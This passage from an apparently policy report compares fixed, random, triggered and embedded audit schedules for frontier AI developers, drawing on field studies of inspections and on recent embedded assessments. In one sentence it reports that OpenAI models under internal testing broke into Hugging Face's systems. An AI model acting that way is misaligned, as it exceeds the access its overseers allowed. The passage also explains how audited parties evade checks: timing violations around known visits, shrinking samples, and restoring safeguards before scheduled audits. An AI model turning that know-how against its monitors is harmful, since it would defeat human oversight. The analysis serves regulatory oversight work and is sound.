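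The idea still works to some extent with only six developers. Four audits a year for each makes 24, or two a month. The regulator could draw two of the six names each month, so that every developer always has a one in three chance of a visit that month. The chance of no visit in six months falls to 9 per cent, the auditors have a steady workload, and anyone who counts fewer than two visits in a month knows that something has gone wrong. However, if the other four developers hear that the month's two visits are over, they know they are safe until the next draw. This matters only for violations they can begin and clean up within a few weeks.

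### Dates under seal

Another remedy is to have a third party, such as a public testing institute, draw the dates instead of the auditor. It draws them before the year begins and seals the list, tells the auditor about each visit shortly beforehand, and publishes the whole list after the year ends. The regulator can then compare the list with the audit log, and the auditor cannot blame a missing visit on the draw.

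The third party can seal the list mathematically. It adds a long random number to the list, runs both through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint in January. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the dates or find a different list that matches it. When the third party releases the list and the random number in December, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that no one has changed the dates. The random number is necessary because there are only about 727 million ways to choose four days out of 365, and a developer's computers could otherwise try them all very quickly.

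If the third party picks exactly four random dates a year, a developer that has had its fourth visit knows it won't be audited again until January. In almost a third of years, all four visits would fall before October, leaving no audits in the last quarter. Deciding at random each day whether to audit avoids this, but the number of visits then varies. With an average of four a year, about one year in nine would require seven or more. Because so few auditors are qualified, somebody would have to keep some in reserve for those years.

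The third party need not wait until December to publish the results. If each day is drawn separately, past dates don't help predict future ones, so the third party could make a separate fingerprint for each day and reveal each result a day later. The developer would learn at most that its auditor had skipped a visit, which it already knew. The regulator would find out about a skipped visit almost as fast as with fixed dates, and could send a replacement.

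Sealing the dates reduces the number of people who can leak them, but the third party still knows the whole list, which makes it a more valuable target than any single auditor. It could reduce this risk by drawing each day's lot that morning, so that there is no list to steal. The auditor still needs some warning to gather a team and arrange access to the developer's systems. That warning is harmless as long as it is shorter than the time the developer needs to clean up. Two days' notice does little to help a company that has skipped three months of safety tests, but it is enough for one that only needs to withdraw a few people's access to a model's weights.

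A regulator could also look for leaks after the audits. Once it has the list of audit dates, it can check whether the developer's records show a burst of activity just before them, such as overdue tests being completed or access rights being withdrawn. If the dates were secret, such bursts should be no more common before a visit than at any other time. A recheck on a date drawn by a different body would test for leaks more directly, though violations that only the recheck finds could also mean that the first auditor is hiding them.

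## What field studies show about predictable and frequent inspections

The benefit of inspecting on random dates depends on how much people relax when they know no inspector is coming. Theory can't settle this, but researchers have measured it in nursing homes, fish markets and restaurant kitchens. Others have tested whether more frequent inspections improve conduct, and the results vary considerably by setting.

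### Nursing homes between inspections

US states must make unannounced inspections of each nursing home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. But 74 per cent of routine inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so a home inspected in January can be fairly sure it won't have another routine inspection that summer.

Gandhi and colleagues compared this cycle with daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and with patients' deaths from 2013 to 2019. Their index of effort mainly reflects staffing. Effort stays fairly high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its faults. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection approaches. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks rise and fall with effort, and a one-standard-deviation increase in effort is associated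 with 5.4 per cent lower mortality. Survival rates predicted from patients' health before admission did not change detectably over the cycle, which suggests that the pattern is not due to homes admitting sicker patients at certain times. In states with shorter cycles, effort rises sooner, which suggests that homes respond to the risk of inspection.

To work out what random dates would do, Gandhi and colleagues first estimated how the violations that inspectors cite depend on effort. Recent effort matters most, and the final week before an inspection accounts for three-quarters of the effort that counts. They then estimated the costs that would make the observed rise and fall in effort a home's best plan. On their estimates, each further bit of effort costs more than the last, and changing effort quickly is expensive. They replaced the actual chance of inspection each week with a constant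 one of about 2 per cent, which gives the same number of inspections, and found that a home's best plan would then be moderate effort all year round. Finally, they used the link between effort and survival in the data to estimate how many lives the extra effort would save.

The gain arises because homes respond strongly to the first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk and less to further increases. Concentrating the risk in a few weeks therefore has less effect than spreading it out. The table shows the lives saved per year compared with no inspections.

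| Inspection dates | Current number of inspections | 25 per cent more inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 771 | 973 |
| As now (partly predictable) | 886 | 1,112 |
| Random, constant hazard rate | 978 | 1,225 |

Random dates save 92 more lives a year than the present system, an increase of about 10 per cent. Lives saved rise almost in proportion to the number of inspections, so randomising the dates has about the same effect as carrying out 10 per cent more inspections. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Gandhi and colleagues put the figure at 12 per cent.

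The present system is already partly unpredictable, but a developer in Illinois can agree on a date with its auditor, so comparing fixed with random dates is more relevant to Illinois. Random dates save 27 per cent more lives than fixed dates, about the same gain as from holding a quarter more inspections on fixed dates.

The main weakness is that these results are simulated rather than observed. Gandhi and colleagues also assume that, whatever the schedule, homes would behave as they do now in the weeks when inspectors may return. Random dates reduce the regulator's information here, as theorists expect, but only slightly. On a scale where 100 per cent is exact knowledge of a home's quality, the regulator's average falls from 56.3 to 54.8 per cent.

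Inspectors also see nursing homes at their best. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that on the peak day of an inspection, a home's nurses worked about ten more hours in total than usual and admissions fell by 9 per cent. Nearly all of this ended the day after the inspection. Records of when inspections began are unreliable, so it is harder to tell how much homes did in advance. The resulting ratings still separated better homes from worse ones, since a stay in a home with an above-median rating lowered the risk of dying within 90 days by about 5 per cent. Such a ranking helps a family choose a home, but it is less useful to a regulator that must decide whether an AI developer meets an absolute standard.

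### Fish vendors who learned the inspectors' habits

Gandhi and colleagues had to infer the effect of an untried schedule, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested different schedules in an experiment. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, each September while it breeds. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 groups of market vendors, and the national fisheries service sent inspectors to them in September 2015. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

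Inspectors visited some groups on a regular schedule and others on days the researchers varied at random. Separately, some groups received one visit a week and others about two. To find out what vendors did when no inspector was there, mystery shoppers made about 900 visits and tried to buy hake.

Sales fell even in markets without inspections, but unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by a further 19 percentage points. Predictable visits reduced it by only 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gap this large between the two schedules would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. More surprisingly, weekly visits reduced the share by 16 points and more frequent ones by only 7, although this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

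Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain both results by what vendors learned from the visits. Each visit made a vendor think further visits more likely, which discouraged selling, but it also showed the vendor how inspectors worked. Vendors began to hide hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, or put it on ice and said that it dated from August, an excuse that inspectors tended to accept. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas hid it or called it frozen. After a fourth visit, practically all of them did. Stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely than others to claim that their fish was frozen.

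Vendors could also learn from a regular schedule where they could sell openly. Each group of vendors moves between several markets during the week, so a vendor who always met inspectors at one market could carry on as usual at another. The same vendors sold more hake, and hid it less often, at the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to visit. Frequent visits at predictable times are probably the worst combination in the short run, since vendors get many chances to study the inspectors and know when to use what they have learned.

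This kind of learning lowers the detection probability in the formula for the deterrence threshold. With the illustrative numbers used so far, an audit rate of 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.5 give an expected penalty of 25, enough to deter a violation worth 20. Suppose the regulator doubles the audit rate to 1, but the developer learns enough from the extra audits to cut the detection probability to 0.15. The expected penalty then falls to 15, which is too low to deter the violation.

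The experiment lasted only a month, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak did not specify their tests of learning in advance. In their model, frequent visits work better in the long run, because once vendors have learned all they can, extra visits only raise their risk of a fine.

### Short warnings and moving checkpoints

Even a brief warning seems to reduce the number of violations inspectors find. In Los Angeles County, several restaurants or shops often share a building such as a hotel or food court. When an inspector visits more than one of them on the same day, the later ones may know to expect a visit. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared each of 1,913 such businesses with itself across 9,545 inspections. Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind, on days when a business was the only one inspected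 in its building.

The true effect of surprise is probably larger, because the first business inspected on a shared day gets no warning either, and the records don't show which one was first. It is still modest in absolute terms, at about one extra serious violation in every 36 inspections. Another possible explanation is that an inspector with only one kitchen to visit looks more carefully.

An experiment on drink-driving in Rajasthan, India, also found that predictable enforcement did little. It covered 183 police stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Police either kept their checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) report in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant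 effect.

CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary of policing research, reports that rotating drunk-driving checkpoints worked better two or three times a week than once a week. One possible reason that more frequent enforcement seemed to help here, unlike in Chile, is that a vendor can hide the fish, while a drunk driver can avoid a checkpoint but can't easily appear sober at one. The summary also notes signs that daytime accidents increased, so some of the drunk driving may have moved to other hours.

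### More inspections in factories and workplaces

A companion to the experiment on auditors' pay in Gujarat tested more frequent inspections by the state regulator. According to J-PAL, each factory in the treatment group received one guaranteed inspection at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three inspections a year. The extra inspections went to factories at random, so officials could not choose where to send them.

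*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that more than doubling inspections of factories improved their compliance only slightly. It also found that the regulator became more than twice as likely to cite these factories for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to identify the extreme polluters.

Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When officials are free to choose, half of the factories receive less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to factories that the regulator had little reason to punish. In simulations, they found that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. That figure depends on their model, because the experiment did not include extra inspections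 that officials could direct. The result is compatible with random dates, since a regulator can use evidence to choose whom to inspect and still pick the date at random.

Inspections reduced serious injuries only slightly, even at dangerous American workplaces. The federal safety agency used a lottery to choose among workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. Levine, Johnson and Toffel studied 13,251 of these workplaces from 2001 to 2010. According to a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over the year of selection and the next three. About a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected. For those that were, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

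At about $3,400 per inspection, this comes to $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, which seems cheap. But the result falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that were not selected had an inspection within the next three years, so the comparison may understate the effect.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency has drawn municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they spent federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, and had audited many of them more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares municipalities on their first audit with those audited before. Auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in those audited before. Corruption also fell by 7.5 per cent where a neighbouring municipality had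 been audited and local media could report the audit.

Both groups faced the same chance of selection, so the difference must come from something an earlier audit changed. Avis and colleagues think mayors were unsure how likely future audits were and raised their estimates after seeing one. An earlier audit also made police crackdowns or convictions 20 per cent more likely. In their model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction in corruption. Mismanagement that fell short of corruption did not decline.

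The auditors measured the corruption themselves, so a mayor who had learned to hide it would have appeared less corrupt. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Their auditors had little reason to take bribes. They were well paid, had won their posts in competitive examinations and worked in teams of 10 to 15. The 8 per cent reduction is therefore evidence about the effect of audits by fairly trustworthy auditors.

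Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested a higher audit rate. In May 2009 the agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, a risk of 25 per cent instead of the usual 5. The share of purchasing decisions with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The higher risk had no detectable effect on the quality of health services or on payments to families who didn't qualify for a cash benefit.

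Zamboni and Litschig argue that the differences depend on how easily wrongdoing can be proved and how severely it is punished. Officials must document each step of a purchase and can go to prison for fraud. Clinic staff can deny a patient's complaint that the clinic was closed, and the worst they face is losing their jobs. The cash benefit was already reaching the right families, because neighbours and local officials can see who has children and a low income. The main caveat is that officials may have moved their corruption to money that federal auditors don't check, or postponed it until the year of extra risk was over.

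Even when an audit is certain, some corruption continues. Avis and colleagues cite Olken's experiment on Indonesian village roads, where 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing and the certainty of an audit reduced this by only 8 percentage points. The effects of monitoring also do not always last. Zamboni and Litschig describe a study of foreseeable audits in Puerto Rico, where audits just before an election cut corruption by about 67 per cent, but the difference had disappeared by the next round of audits. They also describe an Indian scheme for recording nurses' attendance, which reduced absence at first, but within 18 months administrators had undermined it until it had no effect.

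### From thousands of sites to six companies

A study can detect an 8 per cent change in corruption across nearly two thousand municipalities but not among six AI developers, so regulators of frontier AI will have to use estimates from other settings for a long time. Audits also reminded Brazilian mayors that they could be audited, an effect that would be weaker where the law sets a yearly audit, because developers already know how often audits happen.

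The targeting problem in Gujarat largely disappears when a regulator can audit every company, but auditors still have to choose which commitments to check at each one. An auditor who chooses at random will spend most of the time on commitments that the developer keeps. Checking the commitments most likely to have been broken should find more failures, provided that the developer can't predict which ones the auditor will choose.

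Surprise inspections are more valuable when the people being inspected can change their behaviour quickly. Nursing homes adjust their staffing slowly, so even when inspection dates are predictable, some of the extra effort starts weeks beforehand. Chilean vendors could switch from legal to illegal fish in a day, and unpredictable visits had about three times the effect of predictable ones on them. For commitments that a developer can break and resume within days, such as keeping a monitoring system switched on, the 10 per cent figure from nursing homes is probably too low.

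The Chilean results also point to a risk of embedded assessment, because an evaluator who works inside a developer every day gives its staff far more chances to learn what gets checked than a vendor had in one September. But the Chilean inspectors followed their usual routine all month, whereas an embedded evaluator could change the tests as often as the developer changes its models. The mystery shoppers found hidden fish by asking for it. AI auditors could likewise test a product through an ordinary customer account, though this would reveal nothing about models that the developer uses only internally.

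More frequent audits should deter violations that are as easy to prove as a fraudulent purchase in Brazil, such as skipping a required test. Extra audits may achieve little when the question is whether a test was thorough enough, which is closer to the dispute over clinic hours.

The size of the possible harm makes these studies harder to apply to frontier AI. Preventing 3 per cent of injuries is worthwhile when there are thousands of injuries, but an average reduction is weak evidence about the chance of a single catastrophe. In Gujarat, doubling inspections did not help the regulator find the worst offenders. A possible catastrophe justifies spending far more than $3,400 on each audit.

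Penalties differ too. A Chilean vendor risked two weeks' earnings, while a Brazilian official risked prison. If a developer in Illinois risks only the capped fine, more audits there could have as little effect as they had on Brazil's clinics.

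## The dispute over audit schedules for frontier AI developers

Three papers propose audit schedules for frontier AI developers in some detail. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers auditors who report to the developer's own board. It starts from the yearly audit that is standard elsewhere and adds more frequent checks where risks change fastest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing each part of a developer's work as often as that part changes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer permanently, and accepts periodic and event-triggered reviews only until that is feasible.

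The three groups hold similar views, and four people contributed to both 2026 papers. All three groups think yearly audits are too infrequent for at least some of what a developer does. They disagree about how much of the rest needs people permanently on site, and none calculates how a dishonest auditor would affect the proposed schedule.

### Fixed dates

Fixed audit dates work well if violations leave traces that last until the next audit and if what is being audited changes slowly. Both conditions hold fairly well for a company's governance. Years later, an auditor can still learn from records who could stop a release and whether the safety committee met. Gomez and colleagues estimate that audit conclusions go out of date slowly for governance, somewhat faster for systems such as access controls, and fastest for the models themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review of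 governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year.

Regular dates also let the developer and the auditor plan their staffing and compare results over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined four developers in the same month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Using the same period makes the developers easier to compare, but the findings apply only up to 16 March, when that period ended.

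The main objection to yearly audits is that AI companies change too fast. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would leave about three releases between visits. They add that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and such growth can create departments that the last auditor never saw.

Quarterly audits would shorten the gaps between reviews, but Gomez and colleagues doubt that companies could sustain them. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks of interviews and document requests, and quarterly cycles are rare even in high-risk industries. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the areas of highest risk, or for the period after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in capability.

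Charnock and colleagues also object that a developer who knows the audit date can tidy its documents and influence how staff behave. This is a serious problem for evidence such as interviews, because a manager can coach staff in a week. But the manager would struggle to invent a year of committee minutes that agree with the company's emails and release dates.

Fixed audit dates limit some of the damage a bad auditor can do. A dishonest auditor can't sell advance notice of an audit, because the developer already knows the date, but it can still take money to keep quiet about what it finds. If an auditor grows too close to the developer, a regulator can replace it before the next audit. An understaffed auditor can't skip an audit unnoticed, but it can turn up on time and do three weeks' work instead of eight.

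### A simulated firm that knows the dates

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that can plan around its audits. In each of 12 rounds, the firm reports a compliance figure between 0 and 1. The rounds stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the report with the true figure and flags any gap too large to be sampling noise.

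The benchmark has five audit policies and five ways of misreporting. The table shows the results for three of the latter.

| Firm's strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, dates disclosed | Every third round, with a minimum sample | Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 in every round | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
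| Adds 0.05 only in unaudited rounds | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Adds 0.05 and shrinks the sample | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Shrinking the sample helps a firm evade detection because the auditor allows for more noise in small samples. With 1,000 cases, the auditor flags gaps above about 0.03, but with 100 cases it flags only those above about 0.10. More frequent audits don't help, but a rule that flags samples below 500 exposes the firm at the first audit. That rule would also flag an honest firm that had few cases to report. The two remaining strategies are to report figures from two rounds earlier and to pick the most flattering of five estimates. With an audit every third round, both took longer to catch than adding 0.05 every time.

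A firm that knew the audit dates escaped detection under every policy, even when the dates were drawn at random. Burnat and Davidson then tested two firms that did not know the random dates. One misreported in every round, and the other reported honestly only in four rounds when it guessed it would be audited. The auditor caught both firms in all 30 runs, the first after an average of 1.3 rounds and the second after 2.1.

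This result follows largely from the set-up. A firm guessing which four of the twelve rounds will be audited has a 1 in 495 chance of being right, and the auditor always detects a gap of 0.05 in a full sample. A more cautious firm that misreported in only one round would escape four secretly chosen audits two times out of three.

The benchmark shows which kinds of misreporting a policy can catch, but not which it would deter or which strategy a firm would choose, because its firm gains nothing from misreporting, faces no penalty when caught, and never changes its behavior in response to what happens. The auditor in the benchmark always knows the true figure and reports honestly.

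### Unannounced checks

Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British restaurants already arrive unannounced. Evaluators who did the same at AI developers would be more likely to see normal working conditions.

The objections are mostly practical. A developer may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure computers and arrange an escort. It may also have to interrupt a large training run, so few developers are likely to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and include regular unannounced inspections only in the highest, which is meant to withstand a rich and determined cheat. In January 2026 they considered that level infeasible and thought it might be ready in late 2027 at the earliest.

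But most of that difficulty comes from the package's other measures, such as testing hardware for tampering and tracking how the company uses its computers. Once a developer has vetted a pool of auditors and set aside laptops for them, a surprise visit at two days' notice takes little more effort than a scheduled one.

Auditors can also announce the date and keep the subject secret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers about work done largely by AI, to find out whether any human responsible for it understands it. The auditors choose a piece of work and study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at too short notice for anyone to cram. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work is put on hold just as if the researchers had failed, so they gain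 nothing by stalling. A regulator could similarly treat a refusal to admit an auditor on a surprise visit as a failed audit.

Surprise audits make an auditor's integrity more important, because a dishonest auditor can sell the date and a friendly one may reveal it, perhaps out of politeness. Choosing dates by sealed draw makes leaks less likely and also reveals when an auditor has too few staff to make every visit.

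### How many items to check

An auditor can't check every test, access decision and incident report at a large developer, but a random sample can reveal widespread failures. If a share f of items would fail and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. The other columns are from Bodkin and colleagues.

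| Share of items that would fail | Checks for a 50% chance | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the company. An auditor needs 59 checks whether there are 10,000 items or a million, and 45 if there are 100.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure and reports it. If the auditor recognises only half of failures, and has a separate 80 per cent chance of being honest at each check, it takes 149 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one reported failure. If one auditor does all the checks and is either always honest or never honest, that chance can't exceed 80 per cent, however many checks there are.

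Random sampling is also bad at finding a single violation. If one of 1,000 items hides a serious breach, 59 checks have a 0.059 probability of finding it. With a penalty of 100, the developer's expected loss is 5.9, less than its gain of 20. The auditor would have to check 200 items to make the violation unprofitable. Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits to detect a general loss of understanding, and they advise auditors to use signs of risk when failures are rare. A regulator worried about one catastrophic decision likewise needs auditors to always check the most dangerous items and sample the rest.

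### Audits triggered by events

An auditor with few staff would prefer to visit when something important has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, new tools or permissions for AI agents, changes to monitoring, a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. The review can then focus on that event. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside evaluators investigate the models' behavior.

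The weakness is that many of these events are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on the developer to report them. A developer in violation that reports a trigger faces an audit with an expected penalty of 0.5 × 100 = 50. If keeping quiet carries a one in five chance of being found out and audited anyway, the fine for keeping quiet must be at least 200, twice the penalty for the violation itself, to make reporting worthwhile. A compliant developer loses only some time by reporting. Without a heavy fine for keeping quiet, triggered audits will therefore fall mostly on compliant developers.

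Brundage and colleagues partly solve this by having assurance certificates expire. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse if any of them changed materially. It could also have a time limit, which would apply even if the developer reported nothing. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material, and a developer might split one large change into several small ones.

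An escalation policy adds audits when a scheduled audit finds a suspicious gap. This policy also failed against the simulated firm that knew the audit dates. The firm reported honestly at the two scheduled audits and misreported in the other ten rounds, so the auditor never saw a suspicious gap and never added audits. Four ordinary audits would have left the firm only eight rounds in which to cheat.

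Triggers let a captured auditor help the developer without hiding any findings. In the arrangement that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer and evaluator decide together whether an event needs a new review. If they agree that it doesn't, a recheck of the auditor's reports would show nothing wrong. A regulator could require them to record every trigger and explain each decision not to investigate.

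Capacity is a particular problem because the events that trigger reviews don't arrive evenly. Gomez and colleagues say a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If six developers each have four triggers a year and a review takes seven weeks on average, the work would keep 3.2 teams busy. But if triggers arrive at random and reviews vary in length, a standard queueing formula shows that about 60 per cent of reviews would have to wait if there were four teams, and 30 per cent if there were five. The queue could be worse in practice, since competing developers often release models within weeks of each other.

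### Permanent evaluators

Charnock and colleagues make the strongest case for embedded assessment. Evaluators who stay at a company can notice a change when it happens, investigate an incident without first negotiating access, and check whether a repair still works months later. They also don't have to relearn the company's systems for each assessment. American regulators already station inspectors permanently in slaughterhouses and at the largest banks, and at least two at each nuclear power plant.

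The paper recommends that evaluators have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Serious incidents would lead to targeted investigations within the continuing assessment. For now, if there are too few evaluators, the paper allows periodic reviews instead, which would last as long as the work requires, with further reviews after major events.

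Brundage and colleagues and Gomez and colleagues use "continuous" in a different sense, mainly to mean that software checks settings, logs and model behaviour automatically. This avoids the risk of a human auditor becoming friends with the staff, but someone has to make sure that the software works and that nobody has altered it. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that this could become an infinite regress, with each monitoring tool needing another to check it.

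A handful of evaluators embedded permanently in a company with more than a thousand employees can't watch everything. They must decide what to examine each week, and if they follow a routine, the staff will learn it. An embedded team therefore still has to choose between fixed and random checks, and it could pick some of its subjects at random each morning and keep the list to itself.

The best-known objection is that evaluators may become too familiar with the developer. Charnock and colleagues propose rotating evaluators, having colleagues who don't work on site review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a developer they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year. But there may not be enough evaluators to rotate, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit them.

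If an embedded team is dishonest or captured, its constant presence is of little use, because more checks by the same people don't help if they won't report what they find. The developer can also use daily contact to find out how an evaluator might respond to an offer.

A shortage of evaluators can weaken an embedded assessment even if it continues without interruption. One overworked evaluator on site satisfies a promise of continuous assessment but may examine less than a visiting team would. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation groups may have to take staff away from testing new models before release.

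Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic audit lasting weeks or a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one costs $1 million or more, and continuous access costs several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois requires to be audited.

### The first embedded assessments

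The embedded assessments of 2026 have mostly been short. The table lists those at Anthropic and OpenAI for which the length or the number of staff is public.

| Developer and date | Evaluators | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One person from METR | Three weeks | Charnock and colleagues |
| OpenAI, July and August, on the Hugging Face incident | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | Charnock and colleagues |
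| OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August, on the monitoring of its AI agents | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | METR |
| Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people from METR | Intended to be ongoing | CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* |
| OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months | thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* |
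| OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Transluce | Six weeks | thezvi |

The first assessment covered only part of Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, and there was no firm commitment to repeat it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI originally agreed to two days on site and later allowed two more visits so the evaluators could clear up questions about drafts of their report.

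In the three-week exercise on monitoring in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, discovered several new vulnerabilities. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had not verified the repairs that OpenAI said it had made. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

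Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as like an employee's. According to CNA, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that evidence had been redacted. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

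OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The evaluators can't read internal chat, can talk only to certain people, and aren't assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The work is mostly on-site model evaluation rather than auditing as defined here.

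Commercial ties make it harder for evaluators to be independent. Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer, a standard that would exclude Accenture even if its staff are honest.

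Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear the same treatment will tell evaluators less, and keeping evaluators at the company longer won't make up for that.

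### Evidence that a developer can stage

Charnock and colleagues note that surprise adds little when a developer can't easily manipulate what the evaluators examine. The table applies this idea to several kinds of evidence. Its times are rough judgements because nobody has measured them at AI developers.

| What the auditor examines | Time a developer needs to stage it | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|
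| Monitoring settings and access rights | Minutes or hours | Automatic recording, or random checks by someone on site |
| Staff conduct and interviews | Days | Short notice, with the auditor choosing whom to question |
| Policies, risk assessments and meeting notes | Days or weeks | Short notice, or fixed dates with checks against other records |
| Tests required before a release | Impossible to carry out on time after the release | Fixed dates or an audit at each release |
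| Tamper-evident logs | Alterations leave a visible sign | Fixed dates |

Each entry in a tamper-evident log usually includes a mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. If an outside body keeps a recent fingerprint, the developer also can't rebuild the whole chain undetected. An auditor can then read the log months later and learn what happened on a particular night.

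Tamper-evident logs preserve whatever the system wrote, even if it was false from the start, and they don't record work done on a system without a log. Brundage and colleagues expect tamper-evident logging throughout a developer's systems only at their highest level of assurance. An auditor could begin with a few important records, such as who has copied a model's weights and when anyone has switched off monitoring.

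### Whether safety work prevents breakdowns

In Ball and Knoepfle's theory, random inspections suit work that prevents breakdowns, and fixed dates suit work that leads to breakthroughs. Much of the safety work at AI developers seems to be preventive. Staff who contain models during tests or guard the weights succeed when nothing goes wrong, and neglect may cause an accident before the next fixed audit.

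The theory also assumes that a breakdown ends the project and the income from it. The Hugging Face incident hurt OpenAI, which said it had temporarily slowed model development, but the company soon continued. Some breakdowns also go unnoticed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic at first failed to notice some of its own incidents, and a theft of model weights might never be discovered. The less a breakdown harms the developer, the less it discourages neglect, which weakens the theoretical case for random dates.

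Other safety work is closer to research, such as trying to develop a better test for deceptive models. A team may succeed and move on, so in theory a review on a fixed date is better. For containment and monitoring, the practical argument for random checks is stronger than the theoretical one, because staff can switch a neglected safeguard back on before a scheduled visit. A single audit schedule for the whole company would suit one kind of work at the expense of the other.

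### Combined schedules

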